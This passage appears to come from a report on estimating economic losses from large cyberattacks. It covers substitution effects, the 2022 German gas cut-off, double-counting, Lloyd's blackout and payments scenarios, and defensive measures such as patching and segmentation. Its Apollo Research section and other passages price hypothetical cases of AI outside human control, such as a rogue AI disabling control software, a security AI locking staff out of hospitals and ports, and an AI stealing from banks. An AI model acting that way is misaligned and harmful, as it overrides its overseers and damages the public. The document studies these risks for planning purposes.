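output = (0.04 × 0.7^(−r) + 0.96)^(−1/r), where r = 1/elasticity − 1

With an elasticity of 0.1, r is 9. The bracket comes to 1.95 and output is 0.928, a loss of 7.2%. With an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to 0.7^0.04, and the loss is 1.4%. With an elasticity of zero, users need the input in a fixed proportion, so a 30% shortage cuts output by 30%.

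| Shortage of the input | Loss of output if elasticity is 1 | If elasticity is 0.1 | If elasticity is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.12% | 0.14% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.42% | 0.68% | 10% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 30% |

Hulten's rule estimates the loss from a 3% shortage well unless substitution is nearly impossible. The loss from a 30% shortage could be 1.4% or 30%, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which is hard to measure. With an elasticity of 0.1, a shortage ten times as large causes about 50 times the loss, whereas the linear inoperability model would predict ten times the loss.

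Hulten's theorem fails here because it uses the input's share of the economy before the shock. If users can't do without an input, they pay more as it becomes scarce, and its share of GDP rises. Oil sales grew from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so by 1980 the same loss of oil would have done about four times as much damage. When Baqaee and Farhi accounted for the change in oil's share, their estimate of how much the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output rose from 0.23% to 0.61%.

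An assessor can use prices to check whether an assumed elasticity is plausible. In the 7.2% case, the input's price would have to rise about 17-fold, and its share of output would go from 4% to 51%. If prices rose much less in a past shortage of similar size, users probably found it easier to substitute than the assessor assumed.

Baqaee and Farhi add that substitution is generally easy between firms in the same industry but difficult between industries. A shop can switch to another card processor, but it can't replace card processing with diesel. Suppose ten processors each handle 10% of a country's card payments and could each handle a tenth more than they do now. If one fails, the other nine can take over most of its work, leaving 1% of the country's card payments without a processor. If three fail, the other seven can take over only 7 of the missing 30 percentage points, leaving 23% of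 payments without a processor, which is 23 times the shortage from one failure.

Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, warned after the JLR attack that the combined cost of attacks on 20 or 30 such companies could exceed the sum of the individual losses. This holds if the companies are in the same industry or supply chain, but a campaign against unrelated companies might cost little more than the sum.

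### Germany's loss of Russian gas

Germans argued over nearly the same question in the spring of 2022, when their government was considering whether to stop buying Russian gas after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia supplied about half of Germany's gas. In *What If?* (2022), Bachmann, Baqaee and seven other economists forecast that ending Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by 0.5% to 3%. They assumed that Germany could get some replacement gas elsewhere but would still be about 30% short.

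Industry leaders expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, then chief executive of the chemical company BASF, warned that Germany could face its worst economic crisis since the Second World War. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said it was irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models. The critics and the modellers disagreed about how much gas companies could save or replace. If gas is worth 1% of output and 30% of it is missing, the formula gives an output loss of 0.4% if the elasticity is 1, 2.3% if it is 0.1, and 30% if it is zero. A chemical plant that uses gas as a raw material may well have an elasticity near zero, so its managers would expect disaster, but the economy as a whole can buy the plant's products from abroad.

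Germany did not impose the ban, but Russia reduced its deliveries through the main pipeline from June and stopped them at the end of August. German GDP still grew in 2022 and fell by less than 1% in 2023. Gas consumption and the output of the most energy-intensive industries both fell by around a fifth, but the rest of manufacturing held up. In *The Power of Substitution* (2023), Moll, Schularick and Zachmann concluded that companies had adapted much as the forecast assumed. Two of the three had helped write that forecast, but the GDP figures are hard to reconcile with the industry warnings.

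The complete stop was an imperfect test of the economists' predictions, because it came about five months later than a spring ban would have and Germany used the summer to fill its gas stores. The winter was also mild, and the government spent heavily to help households and companies with their bills. An immediate ban might have cost more, though probably far less than industry feared.

German companies had months to change fuels, find new suppliers and redesign processes. A cyberattack gives no such notice, and companies may struggle to replace inputs quickly. After the Japanese earthquake, Boehm and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of substitution between imported parts and other inputs was close to zero in the short run. German companies could also use the rising price of gas to judge how much it was worth saving. If an attack disables the market or the billing system, users may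 not see that price.

The assessor should therefore use an elasticity near zero for the period after stocks run out and a higher one for later months. The length of each period matters as much as the elasticity. A 30% loss of output for two weeks reduces annual output by about 1.2%, as does a 7.2% loss for a little over eight weeks.

### Why poorer countries and small suppliers may lose more

Germany replaced part of its missing gas with liquefied natural gas (LNG) that could have gone to other countries. Bangladesh stopped buying LNG on the open market in the summer of 2022 because it had become too expensive, and resorted to rolling blackouts. Part of the loss that Germany avoided therefore fell on countries that could not pay as much. An assessor who looks only at the attacked country and its richer neighbours would count such purchases as successful substitution.

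Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food and fuel. If fuel prices rise by 50%, a family that spends 4% of its income on fuel must spend another 2% of its income to buy the same amount, while a family that spends 16% must spend another 8%. Governments of poorer countries often have less foreign currency to pay for imports and smaller fuel stocks to release. They also have little influence over AI companies. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind advanced AI, so most other countries depend on models that a foreign government can withdraw.

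A poor country may have some protection if its businesses still take cash and keep paper records. That helps against a failed payment system but not against a shortage of imported diesel.

Small suppliers tend to run out of money before large ones. A parts maker with one customer, weekly costs of £20,000 and £60,000 in the bank can last three weeks if the customer stops ordering and paying. If orders stop but the customer's invoicing system keeps working, and the parts maker is normally paid after 30 days, money from earlier deliveries continues to arrive for about another month. That would carry it through a five-week stoppage. The failure of a customer's invoicing system can therefore bankrupt a firm that would have survived the loss of orders. Many small firms lack the credit lines that the large customers in the NotPetya study had for such an emergency.

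If suppliers close for good, costs stay higher after the attack ends. Baqaee reports from Belgian data that for each 1% of its suppliers a manufacturer loses, its unit costs rise persistently by about 0.3% of its total variable costs. Losing 5% of suppliers would therefore raise a manufacturer's costs by about 1.5%, possibly for years.

### When foreign links reduce losses

The same links that spread damage can also bring in replacements. Germany got through the winter partly because it could import gas from Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium, and could buy energy-intensive goods that its own factories had stopped making. NotPetya did no measurable harm to customers with five or more suppliers in the affected industry.

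Help from abroad depends on spare capacity there and a way to deliver it. A neighbour's surplus diesel is useless if the only port is closed or the buyer's bank can't send payment. The neighbour's government also has to let the goods leave, and it may refuse if it fears its own country will be attacked next.

Importing from many countries also makes disruptions more frequent, because any supplier can fail. It still usually reduces total losses, since several small shortages do less damage than one large one. Suppose a country imports 30% of an input worth 4% of its output, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.1. If all the imports come from one country and stop for a year, the loss is 7.2% of that year's output. If ten countries supply equal shares and each stops exporting for one year, all in different years, each stoppage causes a loss of 0.14%, or 1.4% in total. But if all ten exporters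 run the same control software and a rogue AI disables it everywhere for the same year, the loss is again 7.2%.

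## Adding up the damage without counting it twice

The estimates for markets, energy, oil spills and trade overlap, so adding them together would count some losses more than once. If a factory stops for lack of diesel, for example, the energy and trade estimates both include the loss. Its owner's shares may also fall because investors expect lower profits, which would add the same loss to the market estimate.

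### What to add and what to keep apart

The main figure should be lost output, meaning the goods and services that the country would otherwise have produced. Adding up lost sales instead would count some goods more than once, because firms sell to each other. Suppose a refinery would have sold diesel for $100 million to filling stations, which would have resold it for $120 million. Their lost sales add up to $220 million, but the country has gone without diesel worth $120 million. The assessor should also subtract any output that firms make up later by working extra shifts.

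An assessor should list destroyed property and clean-up costs separately. If a transformer burns out, the assessor can count the cost of a new one and also the output lost until it arrives. But if nobody replaces it, the assessor should not count both its value and all the output it would ever have supported, because its value comes from that output. Clean-up costs are easy to miss in national statistics, which count a clean-up crew's work as output, so a large oil spill can raise measured GDP.

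The total should exclude falls in share prices. A company's shares are worth what investors expect it to earn, so if an attack costs it $1 billion in profits and its market value falls by $1 billion, the owners have lost $1 billion, not $2 billion.

The total also excludes stolen money, ransoms, fines and insurance payouts, because they move money from one party to another. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance was a loss for the company but did not by itself reduce what anyone produced. If the thieves are abroad, though, the victim's country is poorer, and an assessor working for it should show the theft on a separate line.

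### A worked total

An invented country produces $3 trillion a year, or about $8.22 billion a day. An attack cuts its output by 10% for 5 days, and output then recovers evenly over the next 20. On average, half of the 10% is still missing during the recovery, so

loss = daily output × share lost × (days of full disruption + half the days of recovery)

= $8.22 billion × 0.1 × (5 + 10) = $12.3 billion

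That is about 0.4% of a year's output. If renewed attacks extend the disruption to 30 days and the recovery to 60, the bracket becomes 30 + 30 and the loss quadruples to $49.3 billion, although the country never loses more than 10% of its output on any day. Two-thirds of the loss in the short case comes during the recovery, so an estimate that ended with the attack would omit it.

Suppose the total value of shares also falls by $300 billion. This doesn't go into the total damage, but shareholders who feel poorer may spend less, which would hurt firms that the attack never touched. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated from US data that each dollar change in share wealth changes spending by about 3.2 cents a year. At that rate, a lasting fall would reduce spending by about $9.6 billion a year, but if prices recovered within a week, the reduction would be less than $0.2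 billion.

With a lasting fall in share prices, the longer case comes to about $59 billion in the first year. Output might fall by less, since some of the lost spending would have gone to imports. The 3.2 cents covers only what shareholders spend, so output could fall by more if forced selling bankrupted lenders and firms lost access to credit.

### When failures happen together

Two failures can cost more when they happen at once than when they happen separately. Suppose a power company and a water company each lose $10 million a day while their control systems are down, and a specialist crew needs five days to repair either one. If the failures happen in different months, they cost $50 million each. If they happen on the same day and there is only one crew, the second company is down for ten days, and the total is $150 million instead of $100 million.

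Failed backups can have a larger effect. A data centre with a generator loses nothing in a power cut as long as lorries bring diesel, or in a diesel shortage as long as it has mains power. Estimated separately, the two losses add up to zero, but if the power cut and the shortage happen together, the centre stops when its tank is empty.

The combined cost can also be smaller than the sum of the separate costs, because two failures can stop the same firms. If a power cut and a payments failure would each reduce output by 10%, together they reduce it by 20% only if they stop entirely different firms, and by 10% if they stop the same ones. Idle firms also need less power. If a grid is short by 10% of normal demand and closed shops and factories have reduced demand by 6%, the remaining shortage is 4%.

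An assessor should therefore estimate the combination as a separate case. In the first few days, the overlap between stopped firms will probably matter more than the extra costs, which are likely to grow as fuel tanks empty and repairs fall behind.

### Lloyd's blackout scenario

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the University of Cambridge and the London insurance market Lloyd's, estimates the cost of a cyberattack on the US power grid. In the scenario, an unidentified group hides malware in power station control rooms for months. The malware gets into more than 100 sites, but protective relays prevent damage at 57% of them. In July, the attackers damage 50 generators, cutting power to 93 million people in an area that includes New York and Washington. In the mildest version, half the supply returns within three days and the rest within two weeks. The estimated cost to the US economy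 is $243 billion in that version and more than $1 trillion in the most extreme one.

The summary lists four kinds of economic impact: damaged assets, lost revenue at electricity companies, lost revenue at other businesses, and supply chain disruption. Adding these without adjustment would mix property with output and count some sales twice. The insurance claims, which Lloyd's puts at $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion, are the part of the loss that insurers would bear, less than a tenth of the total, so adding them would also count losses twice.

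*Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) gives enough detail for a rough check of its published loss figure. In the mildest version, customers go without 18.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, which is 13.5% of what the region could generate in 30 days at full capacity, or about four days' supply. The region's economy produces roughly $4.97 trillion a year, so if output fell in proportion to electricity, the loss would be about $55 billion. The published figure is more than four times as high. Supply chain losses could explain much of the difference, but according to the appendix, few estimates exist for the cost of large power failures, and researchers tend to extrapolate from rules of thumb.

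Lloyd's judged the scenario improbable but likely enough to fall within the 1-in-200-year standard for events that insurers must be able to survive. The appendix compares the scenario with 1,102 US outages between 2002 and 2014. It estimates that a 1-in-200-year event would leave 178 TWh of electricity undelivered, compared with 67.7 TWh in the most extreme version of the scenario.

However, the outage data contain impossible entries. One lists a thunderstorm in July 2012 that cut off 320,000 megawatts and 148.8 million customers. The scenario covers a larger area than that entry, yet its whole area has a peak capacity of about 190,000 megawatts and a population of 93 million. Somebody probably entered a number of customers as megawatts. Estimates of rare events depend heavily on the largest entries, so the 178 TWh figure is unreliable. Past storms are also a poor guide to how often an attacker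 would succeed.

### Lloyd's payments scenario

Lloyd's (2023) later modelled an attack on the world's payment systems. The scenario begins with malicious code in routine updates to software that financial firms use to verify payments. For days or weeks, customers can't pay, banks can't clear payments, and lending between banks stops.

In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's estimates the worldwide loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, about 0.6% of world output in that period, with full recovery by the third year. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion of this, close to the worst case in the 2015 blackout scenario. The total is larger than the 2015 figure mainly because it covers the whole world.

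The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions of the attack. The mildest would cost $2.3 trillion, with a likelihood of 1 in 30 years, and the worst would cost $16 trillion, with a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 years. Lloyd's must have given the milder versions more weight, because a simple average would be at least $6.9 trillion. Lloyd's also gives an "expected" loss of $140 billion, which is the average loss multiplied by the probability of the attack, implying a probability of 4%. The expected loss may help an insurer set prices, but no version of the attack would cost $140 billion.

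The 1-in-30 figure seems high given the obstacles Lloyd's itself describes. Most payment firms run their own software and may share few dependencies, so only an extremely sophisticated attack could disrupt the whole system. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* adds that the scenario requires several unprecedented attacks on independent systems at the same time. An AI system that could run many attacks at once would weaken this objection, but nobody has yet shown one disabling services in several countries.

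### Apollo Research's estimates

The closest published figures for AI systems acting outside human control come from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI safety. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, but only 12 were concrete enough to price. They sorted these losses of control into three degrees:

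- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, which is a 2011 US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation. Both totals for the invented country would count as bounded. A loss the size of Jaguar Land Rover's would too, if a rogue AI had caused it, and so would a pandemic that killed a quarter of humanity. The category is therefore too broad to help much in comparing cyber campaigns, and Stix and colleagues expect further research to divide it.

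Four of their cases involve infrastructure, finance or the wider economy.

| Case | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that run power grids cause rolling blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 5% to 15% of US and EU electricity demand goes unmet for three months, at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour |
| A security AI locks staff out of hospitals, ports and government systems | $13.3 trillion | Hurricane damage as a share of local GDP, scaled up to the whole United States |
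| Automated companies run out of control and have to be shut down | $16.7 trillion | World GDP falls by 15%, as in the Great Depression |
| An AI system steals from financial institutions | $3 billion | The scenario mentions "billions of dollars" |

The blackout estimate is the easiest to check. Stix and colleagues print its lower limit as $0.82 billion, but their own calculation, 82 million megawatt-hours (82 TWh) at $10,000 each, gives $820 billion. Lloyd's 2015 totals work out to about $13,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour of undelivered electricity, which is within Stix and colleagues' range, so the two studies agree fairly well on the cost of missing electricity. Stix and colleagues' total is higher because their scenario has 82 to 246 TWh going undelivered, compared with 18.5 to 67.7 TWh in Lloyd's. No known cyberattack has come close to causing a three-month shortage on two continents.

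The $13.3 trillion estimate is much weaker. It is the midpoint between calculations based on two hurricanes, Sandy and Maria. Maria did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, equal to 87% of the territory's GDP, and applying that percentage to US GDP gives $25.4 trillion. But hurricane damage is largely wrecked buildings and power lines, whereas the AI in this scenario locks people out of computers. The estimate therefore treats destroyed property as if it were lost output. To lose $13.3 trillion in output alone, the United States would have to produce 10% less for about four and a half years.

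The Depression case is a poor guide to a cyber campaign because its losses come from shutting down companies that the economy has come to depend on. The theft is a transfer. The Binance theft has already exceeded the estimate's upper limit of $5 billion. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of the cases are.

### The argument from past losses

Past cyberattacks have cost far less than these scenarios. John Halstead argued in Transformer that the base rate of damage is low, since NotPetya, possibly the costliest attack in history, did about $10 billion of damage and most other very large attacks cost hundreds of millions. The IMF's April 2024 data support his argument. Extreme direct losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, but only to about $2.5 billion, and even the short case for the invented country costs about five times that. But direct losses exclude harm to the victims'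 customers, which after NotPetya may have been larger than the harm to the victims.

The absence of a trillion-dollar cyberattack so far is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of such an attack in any year is p, the chance of 30 years without one is

(1 − p)³⁰

If the annual probability of a trillion-dollar attack is 1 in 30, the chance of 30 years without one is 36%, so the quiet record is compatible with Lloyd's 1-in-30 estimate. That chance falls below 5% only if the annual probability is above about 9.5%. The record therefore makes a trillion-dollar attack every few years unlikely, but we can't use it to distinguish a 1-in-30-year risk from a 1-in-1,000-year one.

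Halstead's argument is also strong because attackers have had many opportunities, and the worst known result is still only about $10 billion in losses. Anyone who predicts a loss a hundred times larger needs to explain what has changed. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, replies in the same Transformer article that people have never used language models in this way before, so there are no past cases to count, and "we might feel safer than we are".

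An AI attacker could change the number, speed and persistence of attacks. A larger number alone would raise the average yearly loss but not the damage from each attack. For example, if a $10 billion attack happens once in 20 years, ten times as many attacks would bring one every two years. The average yearly loss would rise from $0.5 billion to $5 billion, which would be serious.

Each attack could do more damage if all ten came in the same week instead of over 20 years, because the victims would compete for the same repair crews and nobody would have had time to learn from the first attack. Renewed attacks increase the loss further, and in the invented country they multiplied it by four. These mechanisms could push losses beyond any on record, though there is still little evidence that AI systems can do all this unaided. Past losses are therefore a reasonable guide to an AI attack on one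 company but a poor guide to a campaign against many at once.

### What experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, or 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

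The 21% covers people who use AI as a weapon, including to develop biological weapons, so it is not the probability of a rogue cyber campaign. The survey's category for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, is a closer match. The experts gave it about 17%, or 9% with precautions, but those figures include every kind of harm such a system might do. The $100 billion threshold is also high, since even the longer case for the invented country costs only about half that much.

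Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as beliefs, not measured frequencies, and acknowledge that biases may have inflated some of them. The experts gave all 24 risks in the survey at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, which may mean they were reluctant to give very low numbers. The percentages can't be added together, because one disaster could fall into several categories.

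Even so, the survey is a useful check on Lloyd's estimate. A 1 in 30 chance each year is about 16% over five years, so Lloyd's considers a single kind of attack on payments nearly as likely as the experts considered a catastrophe from any AI-enabled weapon or cyberattack. Lloyd's figure includes attacks without AI, but the comparison is another reason to suspect that the figure is too high. The experts answered before the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026, so their views may have changed.

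### Why severe damage need not be permanent

A loss of trillions of dollars would not mean that civilisation had collapsed for good. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that financial collapse, failed communications or even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically lead to human extinction, because people live in many places and circumstances and some could adapt. A catastrophe would become permanent only if efforts to stop it failed and efforts to preserve or restore what people need for a viable future failed too. Recovery doesn't require rebuilding the same institutions or technology.

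In the four-country scenario, collapse would be permanent only if banks, energy companies and governments remained unable to restore basic services by any means, including paper records and manual controls, and help from unaffected countries also failed. No evidence from past cyberattacks points to such an outcome. But Sienicki and Sienicki note that some institutions and infrastructure may be needed both to prevent a disaster and to recover from it. A campaign that disabled them could therefore make recovery much slower.

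A small permanent loss is easier to imagine, for instance if many suppliers close and investors stay away. If the invented country ended up 1% poorer for good, it would lose $30 billion every year and pass the $49.3 billion total before the end of the second year. Economists value future losses by discounting them, and at a rate of 3% a year, this one is worth

$30 billion ÷ 0.03 = $1 trillion

today. An assumption of permanence can therefore outweigh everything else in the estimate. An assessor who makes it should show the result separately and explain why the country would not recover.

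### Reporting a range

A report on the invented country could present its results like this. The clean-up figure is the upper estimate for the 17-hour pipeline spill.

| | Short case | Long case | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $12 billion | $49 billion | Output falls by 10% for 5 or 30 days, then recovers over 20 or 60 |
| Less spending by shareholders | None | $10 billion in the first year | Share prices recover at once or stay $300 billion lower |
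| Property and clean-up | None | $2 billion | No spill, or one major spill |
| Share-price fall, not added to the total | $300 billion | $300 billion | Investors react equally strongly in both cases |

The figures are whole numbers because a decimal place would suggest more precision than the assumptions allow. A worse attack might cut output by more than 10%, so the short and long cases are not the limits of what could happen.

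The report should also change one assumption at a time to show which matters most. In the short case, doubling the share of output lost to 20% raises the loss from $12 billion to $25 billion. Extending the recovery to 60 days raises it to $29 billion, and extending the full disruption to 30 days raises it to $33 billion. Of the three assumptions, better evidence about how long an attacker could keep services down would therefore improve this estimate the most.

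A midpoint is best left out unless someone can defend it as the most likely result. Apollo's $13.3 trillion is the midpoint of $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion, but it does not describe any event that Apollo modelled.

The probability of the attack should also have its own line, because it is even less certain than the loss. An assessor who can't defend a single probability can give the expected cost for each percentage point. In the long case, lost output and lower spending come to about $59 billion, so each 1% chance of such an attack in a given year adds about $0.6 billion to that year's expected loss.

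## Choosing protective measures before an attack

The invented country's loss depended most on how long the disruption lasted, which is a reason to prefer measures that shorten outages. The right choice also depends on how the harm grows. Patching and varied suppliers limit common-cause failures, barriers and manual controls limit cascades, and trading halts and fuel stocks limit amplification. Any of these measures can fail, and some cause outages themselves.

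### Repairing flaws before attackers use them

A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. If thousands of organisations share the flaw, one patch can protect them all, and each needs only staff time and perhaps a short interruption to install it. But the time available for patching is shrinking. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the financial system, explains in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) that software makers usually had 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder published it. Experts then needed days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but AI models can do it in minutes or hours.

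AI also finds more flaws. According to CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Of the 100,000 flaws that researchers and companies had disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. Companies have to guess which flaws attackers will use. If they could identify them in advance, they would have far less to patch.

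Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. Selected organisations, including JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, can use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The benefits extend well beyond these organisations because a fix to a common program protects everyone who installs the update.

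Once a flaw is found, someone still has to write the patch and every user has to install it, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of the attacks prevented. Access to the AI models that find flaws is also unequal. In July, euro zone banks could not use one such model, Mythos, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. They would benefit from patches to shared software but could not use Mythos to examine their own software.

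Patching doesn't stop an intruder who has a valid password. Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop the WannaCry virus in 2017, told the Financial Times that most attackers won't spend money on unknown flaws if they can trick someone into handing over a login, according to Adevărul.

### When the repair causes the outage

On 21 October 2026, organisations around the world rushed to fix serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*

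Five outages followed in mid-November, and US officials linked them to hurried updates. The explanations in Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) and the IBTimes UK article support that link for only one of the outages.

| Outage | Explanation | Link to hurried patching |
|---|---|---|
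| National Security Agency network | Patches for a PHP flaw, according to the director of national intelligence | Direct |
| Microsoft e-mail and other services | A network change exposed a defect in a fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer | A fix was involved, but Microsoft denied any link to cyber threats or AI |
| US air traffic, halted for four and a half hours | Routers in Texas and Arkansas flooded the network with data | None shown |
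| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in the bank's own hardware | None shown |
| Apple | An internal update | Unknown, because Apple did not say what the update was for |

Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the incidents completely unrelated, though he also said companies' patching sometimes caused short disruptions. The NSA case confirms that a security fix can take down an important network, but it is weak evidence about the other four incidents.

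The ESRB had described the dilemma in June. If too many urgent patches arrive at once, a bank must either leave flaws open for longer or test the patches less and risk an outage. The better choice depends on how exposed the system is. Suppose a successful attack would cost $50 million and a faulty patch $10 million, and that three days of testing cuts the chance of a faulty patch from 2% to 0.5%. Testing then saves

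0.015 × $10 million = $150,000

If the system faces the internet and has a 1% chance of attack each day, waiting three days adds an expected loss of about $1.5 million, so the company should patch at once. If the system is deep inside the network and the daily chance is 0.01%, the expected loss from waiting is only $15,000, and the company should test the patch first.

Installing a patch in stages protects some machines quickly while limiting the damage if the patch is faulty. CrowdStrike replaced its faulty 2024 update after 78 minutes, according to the times in HotHardware's *CrowdStrike Bug Causes Global Microsoft Outages Affecting 911, Airlines And More*, but staff still had to repair the crashed machines by hand, sometimes with an encryption key they first had to find. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of its customers' machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed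 instead of 8.5 million, but the other 99% would have been exposed for two more hours.

### Buying from more than one supplier

Apple and Linux machines kept working during the CrowdStrike outage (Duncan, Gilbert and colleagues, 2024, *CrowdStrike outage disrupts travel and business worldwide after faulty update*). A company that used either alongside Windows could therefore have kept part of its business going.

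Variety costs money, because staff have to learn, monitor and patch two products. It is also better at keeping a service running than at keeping data secret, because it can give an intruder more ways in. If two suppliers each hold a full copy of a bank's customer records, a flaw at either exposes all the records.

The largest suppliers may also be the best defended. According to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) said in November that large providers often have privileged access to the most capable AI models and the expertise to use them. But the ECB also found that, since the start of 2025, about a fifth of cyber incidents at the euro zone's biggest banks, which it supervises, began with an outside provider.

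Using several small suppliers instead of one large one can reduce the expected loss, even if the small ones fail more often. By the earlier figures, a 30% shortage reduces output by 7.2%, and a 10% shortage reduces it by 0.68%. One supplier that provides 30% of the supply and has a 1% chance of failing therefore creates an expected loss of 0.072% of output. Three suppliers that each provide 10% and each have a 3% chance of failing create an expected loss of about 0.061%, as long as they don't share a flaw.

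### Dividing the network

Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only specified connections between them. An intruder who enters the office zone, for example, then has to get past another barrier to reach the pumps. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, advised bank chief executives in a July letter to assume that attackers will get through their banks' outer defences. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) also recommends dividing networks into very small zones where feasible and checking every user and device continually, not just at login.

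Colonial Pipeline might have been able to keep pumping in 2021 if it had had a reliable barrier around its office network. This kind of segmentation also limits the repair work. In the earlier example, 10 crews needed 30 hours to restore 300 substations. If segmentation confined the intruder to one of ten equal zones, the crews would have only 30 substations to restore and would finish in three hours.

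The main drawback of network segmentation is inconvenience. Engineers can no longer fix a distant controller from home, and every useful connection needs a rule and someone to maintain it. Segmentation usually fails because people make exceptions for good reasons and then forget them. A single well-connected machine, like the supervisory system in Booz Allen's test factory, can also give an attacker access to many others. A company should therefore test its barriers by trying to cross them, because its network diagram may be missing some connections.

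The strictest barrier is a one-way gateway, hardware that lets data leave the control network but lets nothing in. The grid operator could still send meter readings to its billing office, but nobody in that office could send a command back.

### Manual operation and islanding

After the 2015 cyberattack, Ukrainian crews restored power within about six hours because they could switch substations on by hand. A company that wants the same fallback has to keep hand-operated switches, paper diagrams and enough trained people. A separate crew kept only for this work is expensive, and skills fade without practice, so operators need to work regular shifts in manual mode.

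Supervisors may unintentionally discourage banks from keeping the ability to work manually. In its November review, the ECB criticised banks for relying too much on manual processes to compile their risk data, according to Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*. The criticism is fair, since manual work is slow for routine use. But if a bank responds by automating everything, its staff may forget how to do the work without a computer.

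Islanding separates part of a power grid so that it can keep running while the rest fails, as most of New England did in 2003. The island must balance supply and demand immediately. If it generates 800 MW and its customers use 1,000 MW, it has to cut off 200 MW of demand or it will collapse too. Planners therefore need enough local generation in each potential island, even if electricity from elsewhere is normally cheaper.

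A grid that operates as an island also loses access to its neighbours' power. Texas could import very little during the 2021 freeze. A region should therefore stay connected in normal times but be able to separate when necessary. If the command to separate can be sent over a communications network, an intruder could split the grid when supply and demand don't match within the separated parts. Relays that respond only to local frequency and voltage measurements reduce that risk.

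### Physical limits that software cannot override

Idaho National Laboratory, where engineers wrecked a generator by remote command in 2007, now promotes cyber-informed engineering. Engineers using this approach start with the worst physical outcome and change the design so that no command can cause it, even if an intruder controls every computer.

A pipeline valve that closes too fast can cause a dangerous pressure surge, as at Bellingham. Software can limit how fast the valve closes, but an intruder might change the setting. No command can override a mechanical gear that makes the valve take several minutes to close, but the valve will also close slowly after a leak. At 2,500 barrels an hour, an extra three minutes of pumping releases another 125 barrels.

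The Triton attackers reached a plant's safety controllers because those were computers on a network. A spring-loaded relief valve has no computer to attack, though it can still fail if someone sets it wrongly, as Olympic did. The evidence for physical limits comes mainly from ordinary engineering rather than attacks, but a spring responds to rising pressure the same way whether the cause is accidental or deliberate.

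These limits cost little to include in a new design but are expensive to add to equipment that has 15 years of life left. Assessors should therefore start with the few places where a wrong command could kill people or destroy something that takes years to replace, such as a large transformer.

### Trading halts

In the United States, a circuit breaker stops share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., and again if the fall reaches 13% before that time. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Regulators chose these levels after the flash crash of 2010, which the older, looser limits had not stopped.

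The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index finished those days between 5% and 12% down and never reached the second level. The halts may have helped, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

China's circuit breakers failed to help and may have made matters worse. From January 2016, a 5% fall in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system that evening. The limits were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt investors had reason to sell quickly, before a second halt prevented them from selling. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, later showed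 in a theoretical model that prices can fall faster as they approach a halt. China's investors were also worried about a weakening currency, so the halts were not the only cause of the falls.

A trading halt costs almost nothing to set up, but it stops people from selling assets to raise cash when they may need it most. A fund that must still repay a loan by evening will sell something else, perhaps in another country. A 15-minute halt is long enough to deny a false news report but far too short to check whether an intruder has altered a clearing house's records. Exchanges could prepare for such tampering by agreeing in advance on who decides to close, what evidence they need to reopen, and whether earlier trades will count.

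### Fuel reserves and stocks of cash

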